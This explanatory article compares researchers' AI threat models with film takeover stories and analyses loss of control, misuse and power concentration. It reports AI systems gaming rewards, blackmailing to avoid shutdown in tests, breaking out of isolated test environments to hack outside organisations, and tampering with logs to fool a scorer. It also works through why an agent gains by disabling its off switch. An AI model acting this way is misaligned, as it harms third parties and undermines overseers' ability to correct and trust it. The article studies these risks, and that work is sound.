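# AI threat models that researchers take seriously, compared with popular depictions of machine takeover

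## Threat models and the film version of machine takeover

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, the steps that would lead to it, and how severe it would be. Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) use several threat models, most of which bear little resemblance to the best-known one, the film story in which a machine becomes conscious and takes over the world. It is hard to tell from these researchers' public statements which threats they take seriously. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most. Only about 3% named existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Yet in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the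 chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported that two other researchers from the company had voiced the same fear without giving a figure.

### The parts of a threat model

"Threat modeling" is an established term in computer security. The US standards agency NIST defines it in the glossary entry *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence of a piece of data, an application or a whole system. NIST's entry for *threat source* includes both a person who sets out to exploit a weakness and a situation that triggers one by accident. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) prefers the term "risk pathway modeling", because "threat modeling" implies an attacker and some harms from AI have no clear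 one. If accidents are included, a threat model has six parts: a source, an intention (or the lack of one), the means, the steps, the damage, and the safeguards that would have to fail.

Chin applies these parts to biological weapons. The source is a person whose intention is to do harm. The means is an AI model with a good command of biology, which could also help with medical research. The steps lead from the model's assistance to a finished weapon and then to its release, and the damage is mass injury and death. For this to happen, several safeguards have to fail, including the developer's customer identity checks and its monitoring for malicious use.

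Many published descriptions of AI threats are incomplete, which makes the threats hard to act on. *The AI risk repository* (2024) is a database of risks from earlier publications, which its compilers tried to sort by who or what causes the harm, whether it is intentional, and when it occurs. Of 1,725 candidate risks, 136 had too little information to classify. The compilers excluded another 87 that did not meet their definition of a risk. For example, one earlier list included regulation with no explanation of how it might cause harm.

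Developers want a full threat model because it helps them decide which abilities to test for before a model reaches the public. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this when preparing for criminals and other hostile users. The company's staff ask what an AI system can do, what kinds of people might exploit it, and what those people would do with it.

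### The film takeover

The popular story of machine takeover is older than the electronic computer. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", a factory sells artificial workers until they revolt and kill every human but one. Their manifesto, included in the plot summary *RUR*, orders the robots of the world to exterminate humanity and adds that work must not cease. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship. When two astronauts plan to disconnect it, HAL kills most of the crew before the surviving astronaut shuts it down.

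In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, a US military defence network called Skynet becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war when people try to switch it off, and hunts the survivors until a human resistance defeats it. In *The Matrix* (1999), most people unknowingly live in a simulation run by machines, and a small group of rebels fights to free them.

Together, these works supply a template in which a machine acquires a mind and wishes of its own, turns hostile to the people who built it, and ends up in open war with them. The enemy is visible, or at least has a name and a recognizable feature such as a red lens or a metal skeleton, and human heroes resist it.

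The Terminator films have all of this, but the other three each depart from it. Čapek's humans lose. *The Matrix* hides the enemy from nearly everyone. HAL is the most interesting exception because it fights no war and may not be hostile. BBC's *AI threats*, an article that compares films with experts' warnings, describes HAL as misguided rather than evil, a machine that protects its mission in a way nobody expected. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL acts as it does because its orders conflict. It has to report information accurately but also hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew, and if the crew were dead it would no longer need to lie.

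People mostly remember the basic template of films about machine takeover. The BBC article recounts how a British television presenter, interviewing a researcher who had warned of extinction, said that as someone with no experience of the subject, he thought of the Terminator and Skynet.

The film takeover is itself a threat model. Its source is a single machine that intends to survive or to rule. The machine attacks with whatever people had trusted it to control, which is missiles for Skynet and the air supply for HAL. In both cases the safeguard that fails is the off switch, because people try to disconnect the machine too late and the attempt provokes the attack.

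The weak step in the film version is the assumption that a machine that awakens will become hostile. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece from a neuroscientist's point of view, calls it almost a natural law of science fiction that a sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive. The piece rejects this idea, arguing that intelligence helps reach goals but does not supply them, and that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved by natural selection, which AI systems did not.

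This objection is stronger against Skynet than against researchers who fear loss of control, because their argument need not assume an instinct or an awakening. In an interview with Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, argues that AI need not be self-aware to threaten humanity's existence.

### Four families of threat

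There is no agreed list of the threats that researchers study. Chin went through more than a dozen attempts at one and judged the categories "fairly subjective". Four families nevertheless take in most of the field:

- Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human direction and people cannot correct or stop them.
- Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to harm others.
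- Concentration of power means that AI gives a few companies, officials or states lasting control over everyone else.
- Social disruption is damage to work, public knowledge, relationships or institutions from the ordinary spread of AI.

Researchers usually suspect that loss of control would result from misalignment, a mismatch between the goals an AI system acts on and those its developers or users intended.

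Shah and colleagues group the risks differently, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (harms from the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems). The labels matter less than the principle behind them, which is to ask which actor, if any, has bad intent, because a defence that stops a malicious person may do nothing about a malicious AI system.

### One crippled bank

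Suppose AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, cause a mid-sized bank to stop making payments, and its customers cannot reach their money for a week. A bank is a plausible example because the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), which presents a survey of 272 specialists, lists finance among the sectors under severe threat from AI.

In one version, a criminal hired the agent to lock the bank's payment system for ransom. This is misuse, and the remedies are meant to keep dangerous abilities from people who would abuse them. Chin lists identity checks on customers, the detection and disruption of malicious use, and stronger security around the model. Shah and colleagues add training models to refuse harmful requests. They would also use AI to fix vulnerabilities in vital infrastructure, so that an attacker who does get hold of a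 capable model has fewer to exploit.

In a version of this case without a criminal, the agent belongs to the bank, which gave it the job of reducing losses from fraud. It works out that stopping all payments would eliminate payment fraud, so it halts them and locks out the staff who would start them again. This is loss of control, and identity checks are useless against it because every user was legitimate. Shah and colleagues propose two defences. The first is better oversight in training, so that the system does not pursue the wrong goal. The second, in case that fails, is to treat the system as an untrusted insider whose access the company restricts and whose actions it monitors.

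They would also ask whether the agent "knew", in a deliberately loose sense, that it was doing harm the developer did not intend. If it did not, they would class the case as a mistake. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. They expect to address mistakes mainly through ordinary engineering practice, such as testing and gradual release.

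A third possibility is that the agent did exactly what its owner wanted. Suppose the owner is a technology group that wants the country's payments to run through its own system, and its chief executive ordered the agent to break the bank so that the customers would have to move. This would be a case of concentration of power. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, misuse goes against the developer's intent, so this wouldn't count as misuse if the group also built the agent. The safeguards against misuse wouldn't fit either, because the culprit runs them. The check has to come from outside the company, through courts, competition authorities or a regulator that can inspect the agent's records.

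Better alignment would make this version more dangerous, because the plan depends on an obedient machine. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that this conflict between alignment and preventing misuse is general. They regard misaligned, generally intelligent agents as a catastrophic risk, and aligned ones as a substantial risk too, because people could direct them to catastrophic ends. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse while reducing the risk of misalignment. They also think methods without this side effect are possible in principle, and they particularly emphasize good governance.

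Finally, a bank run could happen without anyone ordering it or any agent disobeying. Hundreds of firms let agents manage their cash. One agent moves a deposit out of the bank on a rumour, and others see the withdrawal and follow. The bank's own agent holds back payments to save cash, and the remaining agents treat the delay as proof that the bank is failing. Each did what a careful treasurer might have done. The harm comes from the ordinary spread of AI through business, so it belongs under social disruption.

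Shah and colleagues use the term "structural" only for harms like this, which changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented. Chin suggests mapping how agents interact and building shared infrastructure for them. A rule that slows all automated withdrawals in a panic would probably help too, though no single firm could impose it.

In all four versions, customers lose a week's access to their money, so a regulator could not choose a remedy from a report on the damage alone. Actual incidents may also fit more than one version. Stephanie Hare, a researcher on AI ethics, told the BBC that attackers facing high security at banks might release an AI in the hope of getting a little cash and then find that they could not control it. Such an incident would begin as misuse and end as loss of control, so it would require defences against both.

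### Four meanings of "seriously"

Much of the apparent contradiction between statements about AI arises because taking a threat seriously can mean thinking it likely, thinking it would be severe, preparing for it, or worrying about it. A homeowner may buy fire insurance and believe a fire would ruin her, yet think a fire very unlikely and worry about her mortgage instead.

Taking a threat seriously can mean considering it the chief worry. O'Donovan and colleagues asked for "one thing", so respondents had to choose among threats. A researcher who thinks extinction is possible and mass unemployment nearly certain could sensibly answer "jobs". The 3% is therefore the share who put existential risk first, and it doesn't show how many of the rest consider it a real possibility.

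Taking a threat seriously can also mean giving it a notable probability. Hubinger did this for the death of all humans in the next decade. A percentage means little without a stated outcome and period. Researchers can also be alarmed without giving a number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whose post appears in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), wrote that he did not know his probabilities for literal extinction, and in the same sentence called the current pace "frankly terrifying".

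People may also mean that the threat would be severe if it came about, however unlikely it is. The Queensland survey separated severity from likelihood by asking experts to estimate the probability of five levels of harm, from minor to catastrophic. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons, and may revise their answers. The catastrophic level began at a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses, or the global collapse of democracy and civil rights. These thresholds all fall well short of extinction, so a 10% chance of "catastrophe" in this survey refers to a different event from Hubinger's 10%.

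The last meaning is that somebody plans against the threat. Planning doesn't always match belief. Shah and colleagues argue for preparing against severe harms before they start to look likely, because nobody can safely wait for the first one. Yet they leave structural risks out of their plan, because such risks often need their own remedies and new norms or institutions, which makes them much harder for a developer to address. They say much of their technical work will still be relevant to those risks.

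The wording of a company's plan also affects which threats it covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that sets risk thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and defines such scenarios by what a "threat actor" would do with the model. A plan of this kind could include the criminal who locks the bank's payments, but not the run on the bank, even if everyone at the company worried about it, because a run has no threat actor.

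## Loss of control over AI systems

In a loss-of-control scenario, the AI system is itself the source of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes a stricter wording from the same report, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". If an AI agent locked a bank's staff out of their systems for a week, the incident would meet the stricter definition only if restoring their access had been extremely costly. Even a permanent loss of control would not necessarily lead to extinction.

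People could also lose control without any machine taking it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption from AI would do it, and gradual disempowerment involves no revolt at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people might give control up on purpose, by releasing highly independent systems. But the argument that most worries researchers in this field is about systems that end up working against their developers. It has four premises:

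1. AI systems become better than people at planning and acting in the world.
2. Training does not reliably give them the goals their developers intended.
3. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down.
4. People may not notice the problem, or be able to correct it, in time.

Anyone who rejects one of these premises can reject the conclusion, or at least this argument for it. A very capable system with the intended goals would not resist its developers, and developers could switch off a misaligned system that was too weak to stop them.

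### Planning and acting better than people

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists the abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before it could bring about the worst outcomes: planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. Researchers have to assess more than ability, because a system could have these abilities and never misuse them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also covers propensity, meaning how often and why a system uses such abilities.

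One reason to doubt that more intelligent AI would escape human control is that intelligence can't speed up everything. In an Anthropic essay on AI that builds AI, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring an election forward. The computer scientist Conitzer (2026) quotes them in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, where he asks how far an AI that kept improving itself might go and imagines three levels. At the lowest, AI hacks computers and proves theorems far more easily than now but stays in the digital world. At the next, it runs factories and robots but still reasons in terms that people can follow. At the highest, it understands the world in a way people cannot grasp, and asking for their opinion would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Conitzer doesn't know of anyone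 who has worked out which level to expect.

Slow physical processes probably delay benefits more than they protect people from harm. A drug trial takes years, but an attack on a payment system can take hours and requires only the lowest of Conitzer's levels.

### How training can produce the wrong goal

Developers shape a modern AI system's goals through training rather than writing them in code. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, the system attempts a task and a scorer awards it points, known as the reward. Training then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the adjustment depends only on the score, it also strengthens behaviour that earns points without achieving what the developers intended.

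OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions a well-known case from a boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. Suppose the designers award 10 points for each target and 50 for crossing the finish line. The course has 12 targets and takes three minutes, so a completed race earns 170 points. But three of the targets are close together and reappear ten seconds after the boat collects them. A boat that circles them earns 30 points every ten seconds, or 540 in three minutes, so training will favour circling over finishing the race.

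The designers could raise the finishing bonus to 430 points, so that a completed race earns 550. That works until someone lets the races run for ten minutes, because circling then earns 1,800. Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking. The designers could have predicted it from the scoring rules if they had thought of the loop, and it involves no hostility towards them.

A good training score may not show that an AI system has learned the intended goal. If the finish line lay to the east in every training course, a boat that had learned to go east would score the same as one that had learned to reach the finish. The designers could not tell from the score which goal the boat had learned until it ran a course where the finish lay to the west.

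Reward hacking can also have effects beyond the task where it began. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 on a model trained in real coding environments. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

The main objection to this premise is that developers can find such faults and train them away, and they have had some success. Earlier versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to The Jerusalem Post, models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer do this and score perfectly on the relevant tests. Anthropic still treats the problem as unsolved, and caution is justified because a perfect score on known tests does not show what a model will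 do in a situation nobody has tested.

In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on 14 models from six developers and described four kinds of failure. In some, the model complied with a harmful request, and in others it acted on motives of its own. The researchers were looking for failures, so their results show that misalignment is possible in current models but not how common it is in ordinary use.

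### Instrumental convergence

The next premise, known as instrumental convergence, links a wrong goal to a struggle over control. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems of very different designs would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep their goals unchanged, unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

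A small calculation shows why an AI agent might resist being switched off, whatever its goal. Suppose an agent has a task worth 100 points and succeeds 90% of the time if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. Its expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 × 100, or 72. If it disables the switch, its expected score rises to 90. The gain is 18 points whether the task is to cure a disease or to make paper clips. Extra money or computing power also raises the expected score if it increases the 90% chance of success.

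The best-known objection comes from the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in their Scientific American piece against fear of the Terminator. They argue that machines never evolved a survival instinct, and that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in our violent primate ancestors. Orangutans are highly intelligent and live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

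The 18 points in the calculation above come from the task itself, so an agent with no interest in power or survival for their own sake would have the same reason to disable the switch. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this point with the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is dead.

Zador and LeCun's point that intelligence does not come with goals is close to Bostrom's view that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. They disagree with him about what follows once a capable system has a goal. In a 2019 Facebook debate with Russell, LeCun said that designers would have to be foolish to give a powerful machine an objective without safeguards. In the example, a penalty of more than 18 points for touching the switch would remove the incentive to disable it.

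The disagreement is largely about whether training can reliably instil the penalty. If it can, LeCun is right, and instrumental convergence describes a design error that competent engineers will avoid. If training produces goals that only resemble the intended ones, as it did with the boat, the penalty may be just as unreliable. It would also have to cover every way of reaching the same end, including talking the owner out of using the switch.

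Instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give an AI system reasons to stay on and acquire resources, has limits even when those behaviors aren't penalized. A robot sent to fetch coffee loses its reason to stay on once the coffee has arrived, and a system that answers one question and stops has little use for resources. The argument applies most to agents with long or open-ended tasks. Developers are increasingly building such agents because they are useful.

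Anthropic attributes Claude's blackmail behaviour in tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If this is right, a system that never evolved a survival instinct can still learn something like one from human writing. The tests would also be weak evidence for instrumental convergence, because the models may have been imitating stories rather than reasoning that shutdown would stop them from achieving their goals.

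### Noticing and correcting the problem in time

Software runs on computers that people own, and most faults show up while they are still small. Zador and LeCun conclude that even in the worst case, robots will remain under human command. That conclusion holds only if people recognise a fault, understand it and act before the system can stop them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could release a model without knowing about a dangerous ability. Human approval is also weaker protection than it sounds. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding on bail who sees that an AI has labelled the defendant "high-risk". He argues that if an experienced judge tends to defer to a simple system on a familiar question, people will find it hard to contradict a superhuman one about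 the safety of its successor.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, could shorten the time available for fixing faults in each model. If a safety team needs four months to find and repair a fault in a new model, and the next generation arrives after twelve, the team has eight months to spare. If automation halves the interval between generations, the team has two months to spare. If the interval falls to three months, people are using the successor before the team has repaired the original, and the faulty model may have helped to design that successor. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process in which each generation speeds up work on the next.

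This assumes that safety work speeds up less than the rest. Many people at AI companies hope that AI will do the safety research too. Conitzer thinks some help from AI is sensible but doubts that people can hand over the whole job. Building the system that takes over alignment research would be humans' last alignment work, and they would have to get it right without a clear idea of what they were preparing for.

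The best evidence of how far automation has gone comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When they included models from all developers, the measured speed-up fell to 1.4 times.

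Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

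Published research gives a more modest picture of AI self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all concern systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, rather than systems that also change the standard. The latter are limited by computing power, need some outside check on their results, and can degrade when a model learns from its own output. Humans still choose which research problems matter, even at Anthropic, where Claude reportedly wrote more than 80% of the code that the company adopted as of May 2026. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can see only what companies publish, so their survey may miss the most advanced work.

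In a small experiment, Conitzer gave an AI system one general request, and it trained a small language model from scratch. After a second request, it started working to improve it. The new model was poor, as he expected with so little computing power. He was struck by how little he had to do, but he doesn't think this proves that AI can come up with radically new ideas.

### Why developers might go ahead anyway

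Conitzer uses a game between two developers to examine why they might start recursive self-improvement even if they think it is dangerous. Starting the process gives a developer a benefit of 1 and its rival nothing, but both suffer the expected damage, *r*. The outcome depends on the size of *r* and on whether a second project adds to the damage. The table uses his payoffs.

| Damage from one project (*r*) | A second project doubles the damage | A second project adds no damage |
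|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start, and each gains 1/2 | Both start, and each gains 3/4 |
| 3/4 | Both start, and each loses 1/2 | Both start, and each gains 1/4 |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Either both start and each loses 1/2, or neither starts |

The middle case in the second column is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each developer does better by starting, whatever its rival does, but both would prefer that neither had started. At *r* = 3/2, with damage that adds up, starting is a mistake even for a selfish developer.

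In the last and most troubling case in the table, one project is enough to cause the whole disaster, so a developer whose rival has already started loses nothing by joining in. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if living there alone, but each may as well enjoy them if the other is going to light some anyway. People sometimes justify going ahead by saying that somebody else will do it regardless, and he thinks this case fits that argument better than the Prisoner's Dilemma does.

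It is also a more hopeful situation than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each developer would willingly hold back if it were confident that the other would. Creating that confidence is a political problem. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among the industry leaders calling for a more moderate pace, while the Trump administration rejects a slowdown and President Trump speaks of keeping the lead over China. The game cannot settle whether developers should slow down, because nobody knows the value of *r*. Conitzer thinks people do not yet understand the risks well enough to call the process safe.

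### The incidents of 2026

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. According to ASIS International's summary, experts' views ranged from considering future loss of control implausible to considering it likely enough to matter. That summer, three companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

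OpenAI's case was the largest. In July, the company was testing several models on very difficult hacking exercises, on computers it had tried to isolate from the internet. The agents got past the isolation, found ways to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of answers. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and some 1,200 exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents obtained some private data, but the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

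The cause seems much the same as in the boat race, but on a larger scale. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but had read that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so days of further intrusion gained them nothing.

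Some agents also stopped working on their own exercises and began to acquire access and information that might help the group, which resembles instrumental convergence. None of this required a wish to dominate or do damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". However, the exercises were about hacking, so seeking access was close to what the agents had been told to do, and the same behaviour in an office assistant would be stronger evidence of instrumental convergence.

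The agents behaved differently from one another. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. One hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to proceed.

OpenAI's response is the most direct evidence on whether people can correct a problem in time. A team noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the staff who dealt with a related fault in early July did not know how significant it was. Their repairs happened to erase the message board, and the agents had rebuilt it by July 8. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

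Better precautions would probably have helped a great deal. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to make the scorer accept their cheating. Tampering with logs is a form of evading oversight, even if the agents did it to get a higher score.

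OpenAI's account describes no resistance when staff stopped the tests. Because people regained control, the incident does not meet the Safety Report's definition of loss of control, but it makes the report's judgment about capabilities look less certain than it did in February. OpenAI calls the incident a warning shot. One of the outside investigators agreed in Planned Obsolescence and thought there might not be another.

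Much less is known about Meta's case. Meta said in a statement carried by CTV News that an outside testing firm had mistakenly given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another organisation's service. *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta planned to publish more once it had established the facts. Meta's statement shows that the model could break into a real system, but gives no basis for judging why it did so.

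Anthropic found four such incidents in its own tests, all in hacking exercises where the instructions wrongly told Claude it had no internet access. In July the company described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs. In its fuller report, Anthropic blames two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

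The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped once it recognised that it was on the real internet, but reruns suggested that this was partly luck. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the exercise allowed the attack.

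Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to evade oversight. These incidents therefore support the concern about training much more than the claim that AI systems will seek power. They also show that a model can get past a monitor without trying to hide. In Anthropic's test, a new monitor that reads models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

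In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions that it considered less severe, all on outside websites, including some run by US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

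In a simulated version of one of the hacking exercises, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two later Anthropic models. The company could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, and it has given METR access to its records and staff for an independent investigation.

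## Misuse of AI by people

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. As in the example of the crippled bank, that intention separates misuse from loss of control, however much of the work the machine does. The break-ins of summer 2026 were not misuse, because the companies whose agents broke into other organisations' systems had not asked them to. Intention also separates misuse from careless use, such as when a programmer copies a chatbot's faulty code into a hospital's software and puts patients in danger.

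*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the Queensland survey, makes a similar distinction. It classifies harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon under "weapons & cyberattacks", and abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident under "dangerous capabilities". The categories overlap, and an AI that helps to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. This matters for safeguards because a model that lacks the ability to attack is less dangerous both when criminals use it and when it is misaligned.

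### How AI adds to the number of attacks

AI can supply skill that an attacker lacks, save time, or replace accomplices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes underground markets that sell ready-made AI hacking tools to people who could not have written them. It also cites a November 2025 case in which an attacker automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many intrusions. Replacing accomplices also removes a safeguard, because an accomplice can refuse or go to the police.

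A few additional attackers matter a lot when a single success would be a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people would like to kill on a huge scale. Two of them have the skill to try, and each of those two has a 1% chance of succeeding in any year. The chance of at least one success is about 2% a year (1 − 0.99²) and 18% over a decade. Now suppose AI raises the number of capable people to ten, which is still only 1% of the group. The chance rises to nearly 10% a year and 63% over a decade. If each success kills a million people, the eight additional attackers add 80,000 expected deaths a year.

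Eight more fraudsters who each stole $100,000 a year would add $800,000 to the world's annual losses from fraud, an amount too small to notice. AI would make fraud much worse only if it helped a great many criminals or helped existing ones reach far more victims.

With the same numbers, defenders facing ten capable attackers would need to cut each one's chance of success from 1% to 0.2% to bring the yearly risk back to 2%.

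### Cyberattacks

Most hacking starts with a flaw in software, and AI has become very good at finding flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded flaws for the year by 13 November 2026. Another tracker recorded 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searches.

Attackers exploit few of the flaws that are recorded, and many of the people searching for flaws are researchers who want them repaired. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) compared the number of newly exploited flaws with the number newly recorded. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023, fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, and was still about 1.4% in November. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help, so these flaws were no more likely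 than others to be exploited.

If attackers keep exploiting 1.4% of flaws, every additional 10,000 flaws will give them about 140 more to exploit. Attacks often come months or years after a flaw is discovered, so criminals may yet use many of the flaws recorded in 2026. Among exploited flaws, however, the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

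Google's figures are more worrying. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that Google's analysts counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, which is a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. VulnCheck's count rose by only 10% from one half-year to the next, but its list is much longer, with 495 exploited flaws in six months. Google appears to count only flaws that became known and were attacked within the same period, which would make its figures more sensitive to a recent change in speed.

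Criminals have also begun to use AI to find new software flaws. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) describes what may be the first known case, in which several criminal groups found a way around the two-step login of a popular open-source system. They planned to use this method widely, but Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that the company's own discovery of the flaw may have prevented the attack.

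In February 2026, the Safety Report reported no known case of AI carrying out a real attack from start to finish, and it noted that AI systems often lost track of long operations. Models have since become better at long operations. The British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, test them on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. By July, the best models could complete the whole attack in six or seven attempts out of ten, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). However, the network had no active defenders and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies more to a small firm with poor security than to a well-guarded bank.

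It is hard to tell how much damage AI has added so far. Reported attacks have increased, but the Safety Report points out that better detection could explain some of the increase.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The evidence on biology comes largely from "uplift" studies, which compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Two from February 2026 seem to contradict each other.

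Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. About 90% of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards.

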